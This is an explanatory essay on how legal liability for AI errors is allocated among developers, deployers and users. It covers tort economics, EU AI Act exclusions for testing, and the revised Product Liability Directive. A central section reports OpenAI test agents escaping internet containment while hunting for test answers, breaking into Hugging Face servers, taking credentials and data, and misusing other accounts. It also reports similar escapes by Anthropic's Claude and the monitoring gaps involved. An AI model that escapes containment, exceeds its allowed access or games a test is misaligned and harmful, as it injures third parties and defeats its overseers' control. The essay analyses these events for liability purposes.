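# How Legal Responsibility for AI Errors Moves Between Developers, Deployers and Users

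## Who can be held responsible, and on what grounds

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm, legal responsibility determines who must compensate the victim, pay a fine or face punishment. Under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), the system is not a legal person, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies. Who is responsible depends partly on the stage the system had reached: whether its developer was still testing it or had just released it, whether a customer had since changed it, and whether a person was supposed to be monitoring it.

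### One wrong dose at different stages

In a hypothetical case, a program that suggests drug doses to hospital doctors recommends ten times the right amount for a patient on a blood thinner. A nurse gives the drug, and the patient has a major bleed and survives with lasting damage.

Suppose this happens in a trial, before anyone has sold the program. The possible defendants are the company that built it, the hospital that let the trial run on its ward and the doctor in charge of the trial. The patient's lawyer will mostly ask whether they ran the trial carefully, and especially why an unproven suggestion reached a nurse before anyone checked it. The special rules on defective products may not help the patient yet, because they generally apply only once a product has gone on sale or into service.

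In the first week of sale, the company becomes the party most likely to be held responsible. The error was in the program when it left the company, so the patient can claim that the product itself was defective. The case against the hospital is weaker because it has had only a few days to notice a problem, but it would be much stronger if the hospital's technicians had switched off a dose limit during installation.

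A year later the hospital retrains the program on its own patient records, and the retraining introduces the error. Now the original developer can argue that this is no longer its product. EU law has a rule for the situation. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, the EU AI Act, the Union's main statute on artificial intelligence, treats a later party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider, with the duties of a company that built it. (High-risk is the Act's category with the heaviest duties; it includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.)

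Finally, suppose the program flags the dose as far outside the normal range, and the doctor dismisses the warning and signs the order. The doctor can now be held responsible too, and so can the hospital as employer. The developer gains the defence of *novus actus interveniens*, a new act by somebody else that breaks the chain between the original carelessness and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses this defence in cases where users trick a model past its safeguards, and argues that developers with weak safeguards should not be able to rely on it. A similar limit seems right in the hospital case if the program raises forty false alarms a day, because the developer could have foreseen that a doctor would eventually dismiss a genuine warning.

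The stages that matter legally are testing, release, modification, use by an organisation and supervision by a person. Testing runs up to release. In EU terms, release is either placing a product on the market (first making it available in the EU) or putting it into service (its first use in the EU for its intended purpose, even if it was never sold). Modification is a later change to the system. The last three stages can overlap. For example, a hospital that retrains a program may also use it every day and employ the doctor who checks it.

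The terms for the parties vary between sources. "Developer" is the general word for whoever builds a model or system. The AI Act's term is "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The term in product liability law is "manufacturer". Under the Act, the hospital is a "deployer", an organisation using AI under its own authority. The doctor is the end user, the person who operates the system or acts on its output. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful. They use "deployer" only for the firm between the developer and the hospital that adapts a model for a particular job, and call the hospital a user.

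Reed and colleagues' more substantial point is that no single party has all the relevant information, so putting every duty on one of them makes it answer for things it could neither know about nor control. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not how customers will use it. The organisation using it knows its own patients and routines but may not know about limitations that engineers found two companies further up the supply chain.

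### Compensation, fines and punishment

Most claims for compensation rest on fault-based liability, under which the defendant owes money only if it was careless or broke a duty. In an American negligence case, the patient must establish a duty of care, a breach, a causal link, a close enough connection between the breach and the injury, and a loss. A claim can fail on causation alone. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell gives the example of a surgeon who operates negligently but is not liable because the patient would have died even if the operation had been perfect.

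Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the bleeding. A program is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American "strict" product liability has moved back towards negligence for design and warning defects, where a claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. A claim over a dosing program that works exactly as designed but harms someone would probably have to meet one of these tests. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products released from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software.

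An authority can enforce a regulatory duty even if nobody has been hurt. It can fine a developer for skipping a required risk assessment, for example, but none of the money goes to the patient. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether regulation works better than lawsuits: how much the authority knows about the risk compared with the parties, whether the parties could pay for the harm they might do, how likely they are to escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. A start-up with only €50,000 has little to fear from lawsuits by fifty injured patients, because it can't lose more than it has. A rule that applies before release binds the start-up before its product can hurt anyone.

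Individuals usually bear criminal and professional punishment. A prosecutor can charge a doctor with causing injury by gross carelessness, and a medical board can suspend the doctor's licence. Insurance can cover the damages, but the doctor has to serve any criminal sentence personally.

A single wrong dose can have several legal consequences, and they need not fall on the same party. The hospital's insurer may compensate the patient while the medical board disciplines the doctor and a regulator fines the developer over its paperwork. The split can also favour the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that current regimes expose the human supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

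### Several defendants and one victim

When more than one party is at fault for the same injury, the law needs a rule for who pays the victim. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate two such rules with a loss of $100,000, for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. Deducting the victim's share leaves $99,000. Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000, and if B is bankrupt, the victim does not recover B's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from A, so A bears the risk that B cannot pay.

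A party that has paid more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others. This right is called recourse, and it is worth only as much as the other party can pay. In New York harbour in January 1944, for example, a deckhand from the tug *Carroll* and a "harbormaster" employed by the Grace Line, which had chartered the tug, retied the barge *Anna C* badly. She drifted off with five other barges, struck a tanker's propeller, leaked and sank. Her own attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and if someone had been aboard to call for help, nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit meant the loss from the sinking to be split equally among the barge's owner, the Grace Line and the tug's owner. But the barge's owner could collect half of the loss from the Grace Line, which then had to recover a sixth of the loss from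 the tug's owner, whose liability maritime law capped at a limited fund. The court noted that if the fund ran short, the Grace Line would not recover all of its contribution.

Shares of fault also depend on the people who assign them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm by generative AI. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear any fault. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the person using the AI instead of the company deploying it. Much of this shift came from rescaling everyone's share, and a stricter count that allows for this gives 26 of 95 verdicts. Any fault moved to the victim reduces the victim's compensation. The participants read short scenarios online and heard no arguments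 from lawyers.

Legislators can decide in advance how responsibility is divided. For certain discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### What liability is for

The *Anna C* is famous for a different part of the judgment. To decide whether the barge's owner was careless in leaving her unattended, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the probability P that she would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

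B < P × L.

Suppose checking every unusual dose costs a hospital €10,000 a year and would prevent a €1 million injury that otherwise has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss, P × L, is €50,000, so skipping the check is negligent, but it would not be if the check cost €60,000. Hand did not mean this as a literal calculation, and had warned in an earlier case that the factors hardly lend themselves to quantitative estimates. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test he applied differs somewhat from the one economists now teach under his name. The modern version weighs the cost of each extra precaution against the extra loss it prevents.

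Economists took up the formula because it turns liability into an incentive. Shavell writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident given that care, and h for the harm. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, and x\* is the level of care that does so. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the care and for every accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h and it chooses x\*. Under negligence, with the legal standard set at x\*, an injurer who meets the standard pays only x\*. One who falls short pays x + p(x)h, which is never less than x\* + p(x\*)h, so the injurer again chooses x\*.

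A court applying strict liability needs to know only the harm, whereas a court applying negligence must work out what the best level of care was and what the defendant actually did, which is hard when a neural network is involved. Negligence also gives careful defendants no reason to limit how much of an activity they do. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses the example of taxis. If careful drivers owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, their fares will not include the cost of those accidents, and people will take too many rides. Likewise, a hospital that owes nothing as long as it is careful has no reason to ask whether it should run every prescription through the program.

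In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the cost of accidents and of avoiding them as far as it fairly can. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts place the loss on the party best able to weigh those costs and act on the result, instead of doing the cost-benefit analysis themselves. To show what can go wrong under other rules, they describe a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend $50 or lose the case.

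Lawyers shorten this to the "cheapest cost avoider". Shavell notes in a footnote that the shorthand assumes one party's precaution is enough by itself to prevent the accident. That is often untrue with AI systems, because the developer can remove some errors and the hospital can catch some of the rest.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the dosing program causes an expected €500,000 of harm a year. The developer can prevent 60% of that harm with a fix that costs €100,000 a year. The deployer can prevent half of whatever harm remains by having a pharmacist review the suggestions, which costs €80,000 a year.

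| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Fix only | €100,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Review only | €80,000 | €250,000 | €330,000 |
| Both | €180,000 | €100,000 | €280,000 |

The best result is both. Assume that every victim sues and wins in full.

If only the developer pays, it builds the fix because €300,000 is less than €500,000. The deployer owes nothing either way, so it keeps its €80,000. The total cost is €300,000.

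If only the deployer pays, it hires the pharmacist and the developer does nothing. The total is €330,000, which is €30,000 worse, because the law puts the loss on the party with the weaker precaution.

Now suppose the developer pays the victims, but if the deployer skipped the review, the developer can recover the cost of the harm the review would have prevented. With the fix in place, the review prevents €100,000 of harm for €80,000, so skipping it is negligent by Hand's formula, and the deployer would rather pay for the pharmacist than repay the developer. The developer, expecting the review, still builds the fix because it costs €100,000 and cuts the harm from €250,000 to €100,000. The total cost, including the remaining harm, is €280,000, of which the developer bears €200,000 and the deployer €80,000.

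This depends on how much the developer can recover from the deployer. If a court let the developer recover only a third of the remaining €200,000, skipping the review would cost the deployer about €67,000, and the deployer would skip it. The gain over the fix alone is also only €20,000 a year, and a single dispute over whether the pharmacist really checked could cost that much. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

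A pure negligence rule could produce the same €280,000, with both parties careful and neither liable, but the patients would bear the last €100,000. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that Hand's formula leaves victims with the cost of any accident that is not worth preventing, and that whether this is fair is a separate question from whether it is efficient.

A contract could produce the same result. If the law makes only the developer pay, the developer can offer the deployer €90,000 to do the review, which leaves each of them €10,000 better off. If only the deployer pays, it can offer the developer €125,000 for the fix, which costs the developer €100,000 and saves the deployer €150,000. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument, which holds when bargaining costs nothing and both sides know the numbers.

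A developer will often misjudge how much harm a pharmacist's review prevents. If it thinks the pharmacist catches a third of the remaining harm rather than half, it values the review at about €67,000 and will not pay €80,000 for it. The developer also can't easily tell a real review from a pharmacist clicking "approve". Accident records would help, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury investigation findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence.

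Bargaining can fail because of its timing, even when everyone knows the numbers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that chooses its safety spending before it negotiates fees with customers. The provider may underinvest because the customers keep part of the benefit. In the dosing example, a deployer that bears all the losses gains €150,000 from a finished fix. If the two later negotiate an even split of that gain, the developer gets €75,000 for a fix that costs €100,000, so it will not build it.

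Poor information weakens liability as well as contracts. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, where neither knows what prevention would cost the other. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other, and both take too little care. Fines avoid this problem because a regulator can impose them for a missing precaution without waiting for an accident. They assume an ideal regulator, though, and set aside the possibility that the industry captures it.

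## Harm during testing: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The hospital trial in the dosing example had three possible defendants. A company that tests a model on its own computers is usually the only one, because no customer has the product yet and outsiders may not know about the test. In July 2026, an OpenAI test of this kind ended with a break-in at another company.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Hundreds of agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

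### What the agents did and what OpenAI knew

The agents were looking for answers to the test and, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, inferred that Hugging Face might store them. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of that company's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a user's account at another online service and a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

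The agents ran on two models. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that "was never intended for public release", according to an update to OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI ran both without the safeguards in customers' versions because it wanted to measure their maximum capabilities.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it days later. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged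 suspicious activity inside its own network. On 20 July, after comparing findings with Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

The warnings before the attack may matter more to a court. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, the company took a compromised internal system offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

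OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, B in Hand's formula, the burden of taking precautions, would be little more than the cost of extending an existing tool to another set of tests. OpenAI had a reason to remove the safeguards that stop a model from attacking, since they would have hidden what it wanted to measure, but an alarm that only calls in staff would not have changed the measurement. OpenAI's estimate benefits from hindsight, however, because the company improved its monitors while studying this incident.

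Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, citing reports that several leading developers were investigating thousands of such incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

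### California's public nuisance suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. One of the two claims is public nuisance, an old tort for conduct that harms the public, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. In California, a public nuisance has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Hugging Face is a single company, so the state argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that other people should not have to pay to protect themselves from it.

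California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named in the complaint, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

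In its other claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This claim could succeed even if the nuisance claim failed, because a misleading assurance about safety can be unlawful whether or not a break-in occurs.

The state wants an injunction, disgorgement (surrender of the gains from unlawful conduct), an order to end the nuisance and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends largely on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, it would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading communication separately can produce far more. California's courts did this in a case about pelvic mesh implants and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in penalties.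 Orders to end a nuisance can also be expensive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable to pay into a fund for removing lead paint hazards from older homes. None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. This would be a weak defence to a claim of carelessness. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

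OpenAI has a stronger argument on foreseeability. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", whereas OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and to previously unknown software flaws. Both could be partly right, since a company can foresee that agents will try to escape without foreseeing how. California courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than its exact mechanism. That favours the state, as does OpenAI's concession that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

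### The computer crime suit and the autonomy defence

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI in a complaint dated 29 September. The complaint relies on Penal Code section 502, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes access to it. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems through about 700 agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

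Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out one version of the defense that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A developer cannot present its own software as a new actor that breaks the chain of causation.

The section leaves other defences in place, so a defendant can still offer evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was also at fault. If Hugging Face sued for damages, OpenAI could argue that the suppliers of the flawed software should bear a share. The section also does not create a new right to sue, so a plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing claim.

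LASST will have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Staff knew by 27 June that agents were misusing an internal system, and the company restarted the tests ten days later. That is good evidence of carelessness, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's servers. LASST also cites an independent report by the research nonprofit METR, which found that some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. This would prove OpenAI's knowledge only if a court attributed the agents' reasoning to the company, much as it attributes an employee's knowledge to an employer, and section 1714.46 does not provide for that. The finding would help a plaintiff more in a negligence case, which requires foreseeability rather than knowledge.

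The Unfair Competition Law also requires LASST to show that it was itself injured. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where an association's staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, as long as that time was separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST will probably have to document which briefings it would have held even if it had not planned to sue.

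LASST is seeking its legal fees and an injunction against "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through AI agents, but not damages. Because of the word "knowingly", the injunction might not cover another escape that OpenAI failed to notice. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Coverage of the two cases up to mid-November mentions no ruling on either, and the state had only just filed its suit.

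LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the nonprofit went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. Hugging Face's chief executive had thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI had given the company access to its models' restricted cybersecurity capabilities. Whatever Hugging Face's reasons, a victim that works with the developer may prefer help to a lawsuit. Shavell's analysis favours regulation in cases like this, where a developer may escape being sued.

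### The same test under EU law

The EU AI Act does little to fill that gap because it largely doesn't apply to testing. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

OpenAI's prototype fits the exclusion for testing before release more easily than the one for scientific research. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, but it is a commercial developer whose research feeds into products, so whether the prototype was "solely" for scientific research is open to dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to bring under either exclusion. OpenAI was already selling the model, so it would struggle to describe the test as taking place before release, although it could argue that the version it tested, with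 safeguards removed, was a different model.

Article 2(8) has two limits. The activity must comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI's agents acted outside the laboratory, but OpenAI had not planned to test them there, so their accidental escape probably does not count as real-world testing. Oddly, a developer whose agents escape from a laboratory test into the public's computers may not have to meet any of the many conditions that apply to a planned trial among members of the public.

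Article 60 sets those conditions for many high-risk systems. Before a trial outside a regulatory sandbox, the developer must submit a plan to an authority for approval and register the trial. It generally needs informed consent from the people taking part, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. After a serious incident, the developer must report it and either fix the problem at once, suspend the trial or end it.

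Article 57 deals with regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a developer builds and tests a system under an authority's supervision before release. They have little in common with the isolated computers that engineers call sandboxes. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act.

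Under both articles, third parties can still claim compensation from a developer under the ordinary liability law of the EU and its member states. The Act identifies who may have to pay but does not specify when, and it does not require insurance. The EU's rules on clinical investigations of medical devices, by contrast, require member states to have a system for compensating injured participants, such as insurance or a guarantee. The patient in the hospital trial could therefore be better protected than a rejected applicant in the trial of a hiring tool.

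Product liability law would not help Hugging Face either. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the product directive, and a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The revised directive keeps this defence from the 1985 version.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the older defence narrowly. In *Veedfald* (2001), a donated kidney became unusable after a Danish hospital flushed it with a defective fluid made in a hospital pharmacy. The defence failed even though nobody had sold the fluid, because the hospital had used it to treat a patient. A hospital that builds its own dosing program and uses it on the ward could also lose the defence. OpenAI's position is stronger because the court suggested that the defence covers uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before manufacture is complete,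 and the escape of a prototype is close to that.

That leaves national tort law. The place where the damage occurred generally determines which country's law applies. Under German law, Hugging Face would usually have to prove fault. French law makes people liable without fault for damage caused by things in their keeping, but it is uncertain whether software counts as such a thing. These differences are one reason people have called for a new EU liability act.

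### When do duties for general-purpose models begin?

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks large enough to affect the EU market or the public as a whole. The Commission and some lawyers disagree about when these duties begin.

In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission says that a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns from huge amounts of data, so the developer must manage systemic risks from then on, even if release is months away. The Act gives this view some support, since Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and a recital calls for measures throughout the life cycle.

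The opposing view is that the Act regulates only products on the market. It defines a provider as someone who releases a system or model, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) also supports this view. The Commission's guidelines cannot override these provisions, because they are not binding and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents.

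The critics seem to have the better argument about a prototype that never goes on sale, but their case is weaker for a model that does, because a duty to manage risks from development would mean little if it began only after development had finished. The Commission may therefore find it easiest to pursue OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model played the smaller part in the attack. Its agents, for instance, copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

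A shared pre-training run could also matter. The Commission treats later work by the same developer on the same pre-training run as part of one model's life cycle. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release. OpenAI stresses that it was a distinct model with different post-training, the later phase that shapes much of a model's behaviour. On the Commission's reading, the two would still count as one model if they shared a pre-training run.

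In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Its sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

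A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could also contest a fine on that ground, unless the Commission bases the fine on failures that continued into August.

### Incentives before release

During an internal test, no deployer shares the work of preventing harm, and only the developer can decide whether to run the test, how to contain it and when to stop. Hugging Face could improve its own security, but it did not know about the test and had no chance to refuse it. The pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was in the same position. The two sides cannot bargain as Coase described when neither knows in advance who the victim will be.

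Suppose a developer gains €1 million from running a test with the safeguards off, and everyone else gains €3 million because defenders learn which attacks to prepare for. Without monitoring, the test causes an expected €2 million of harm to outsiders. Monitoring costs €300,000 and reduces the expected harm to €100,000. A developer that doesn't have to pay for the harm saves €300,000 by skipping the monitoring and leaves outsiders to bear the €2 million. If it does have to pay, it buys the monitoring and still runs the test, because the monitoring and the remaining harm cost it €400,000 in total, which is less than its €1 million gain.

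If monitoring could cut the harm only to €900,000, the test would cost a liable developer €1.2 million. The developer would cancel it, even though the test is worth €4 million to society. Liability can therefore discourage useful safety testing when most of the benefit goes to others. A subsidy for such tests would address this better than an exemption from liability, which would also cover tests that benefit only the developer.

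An exemption that ends at release also gives a developer fewer legal obligations for keeping a powerful model inside the company than for selling it. The Commission's life-cycle reading removes that advantage only for models that eventually go on sale. A developer could use its riskiest models internally, for example to help build their successors, and call them research prototypes. It would still have other reasons to be careful. OpenAI says its response to the incident, which included pausing some training, caused significant cost and delays to its research.

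Liability may also discourage companies from being open about incidents. LASST took much of its account of the attack from OpenAI's published report, so a company that expects to be sued has a reason to publish less. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, since a developer could no longer protect itself by staying silent. The EU requires such reports for planned real-world trials, but the requirement may not cover an internal test that affects systems outside the company.

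## Release to the market: the revised EU Product Liability Directive

OpenAI's prototype probably fell outside product liability law because OpenAI never released it. Once a company releases an AI system in the EU, anyone it injures no longer has to prove that someone was careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires every member state to give injured people a claim against the manufacturer of a defective product. It covers products released after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs those released earlier. The new directive was first printed with the date 9 December, which would have left products released on that day covered by neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

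The directive's articles bind the member states. The European Parliament and Council also adopted 64 recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles but are not binding.

### What the 1985 directive left uncertain

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. A car, including the software that controlled its brakes, was plainly a product. A program that a customer downloaded or used through a website was harder to classify, because it is not a physical object and in some ways resembles a service. The Commission told Parliament in the late 1980s that the directive covered software, but the EU's Court of Justice never settled the question.

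In the nearest case, *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A software company could have argued that its program also only gave advice.

### Products, claimants and damage

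Article 4 of the new directive includes software in its definition of a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover bare source code or the contents of an e-book.

Generative AI will make that distinction harder to apply. If a chatbot tells a diabetic to inject forty units of insulin, its output is text, like the horseradish column, but the software produced that text by running, and under recital 13 software can cause damage "through its execution". An app sold for calculating doses should count as a product on either view, but the status of a general chatbot's medical advice is less certain.

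The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a code library is therefore not liable for it, but a company that builds the library into a product is liable for the whole product, including the library. Software does not qualify for the exclusion just because it is free of charge. Under recital 14, supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify either. This doubt seems justified, and if the tool's source code is closed, the exclusion does not apply.

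Only natural persons have a claim, although their heirs, an insurer that has already paid them or an organisation acting for a group can bring it. Article 6 covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

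The directive covers damage to a laptop used for both work and games, but not the loss of a file used for both. Replacing lost data must also cost money, so a person with a free backup usually has no loss to claim. Under the old rules, claimants could not recover the first €500 of property damage. The adopted text of the new directive sets no minimum, although some summaries mention a threshold of €1,000.

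A claimant who suffers a listed kind of damage can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive does not cover financial loss that doesn't result from injury, property damage or lost data, nor does it cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

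### When is an AI system defective?

A product is defective under Article 7 if it falls short of either the safety the law requires or the safety that the public at large, rather than the particular victim, may expect. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, cybersecurity rules, the needs of the intended users and foreseeable use, which covers some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lapse of concentration. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing every possible side effect, and a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

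One of the listed circumstances is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under Recital 32, which is more direct than the article, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This weakens the argument that nobody programmed the system to do what it did.

Courts can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The Court of Justice accepted this in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. This rule could matter more for software, because copies of one version are normally identical, so one successful claim may help every other user of that version. An app that adapts to each user would be an exception.

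The harder problem is how safe an AI system has to be. Suppose an app recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 recommendations, while patients working out their own doses make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000. A court could treat every dangerous dose as a malfunction, because nobody expects a dosing app to recommend one. It could also look at the app's overall record and find it safer than patients' own calculations. Article 7 permits both approaches, and only judgments will show which one courts prefer. The first seems closer to how they treat other products, since the manufacturer of a bottle that explodes gains little by showing that its bottles explode less often than other manufacturers' bottles.

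### Who has to pay

The manufacturer is the main defendant. Under Article 4, a manufacturer can also be a company that has someone else build the product or that sells another company's product under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration, and the component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, so an AI model inside an app can be one.

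If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer and against the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. If neither exists, liability falls on the fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods. A shop or other distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify a liable party in the EU and the distributor does not name either such a party or its own supplier within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace that gave an average consumer the impression that it was selling the product itself.

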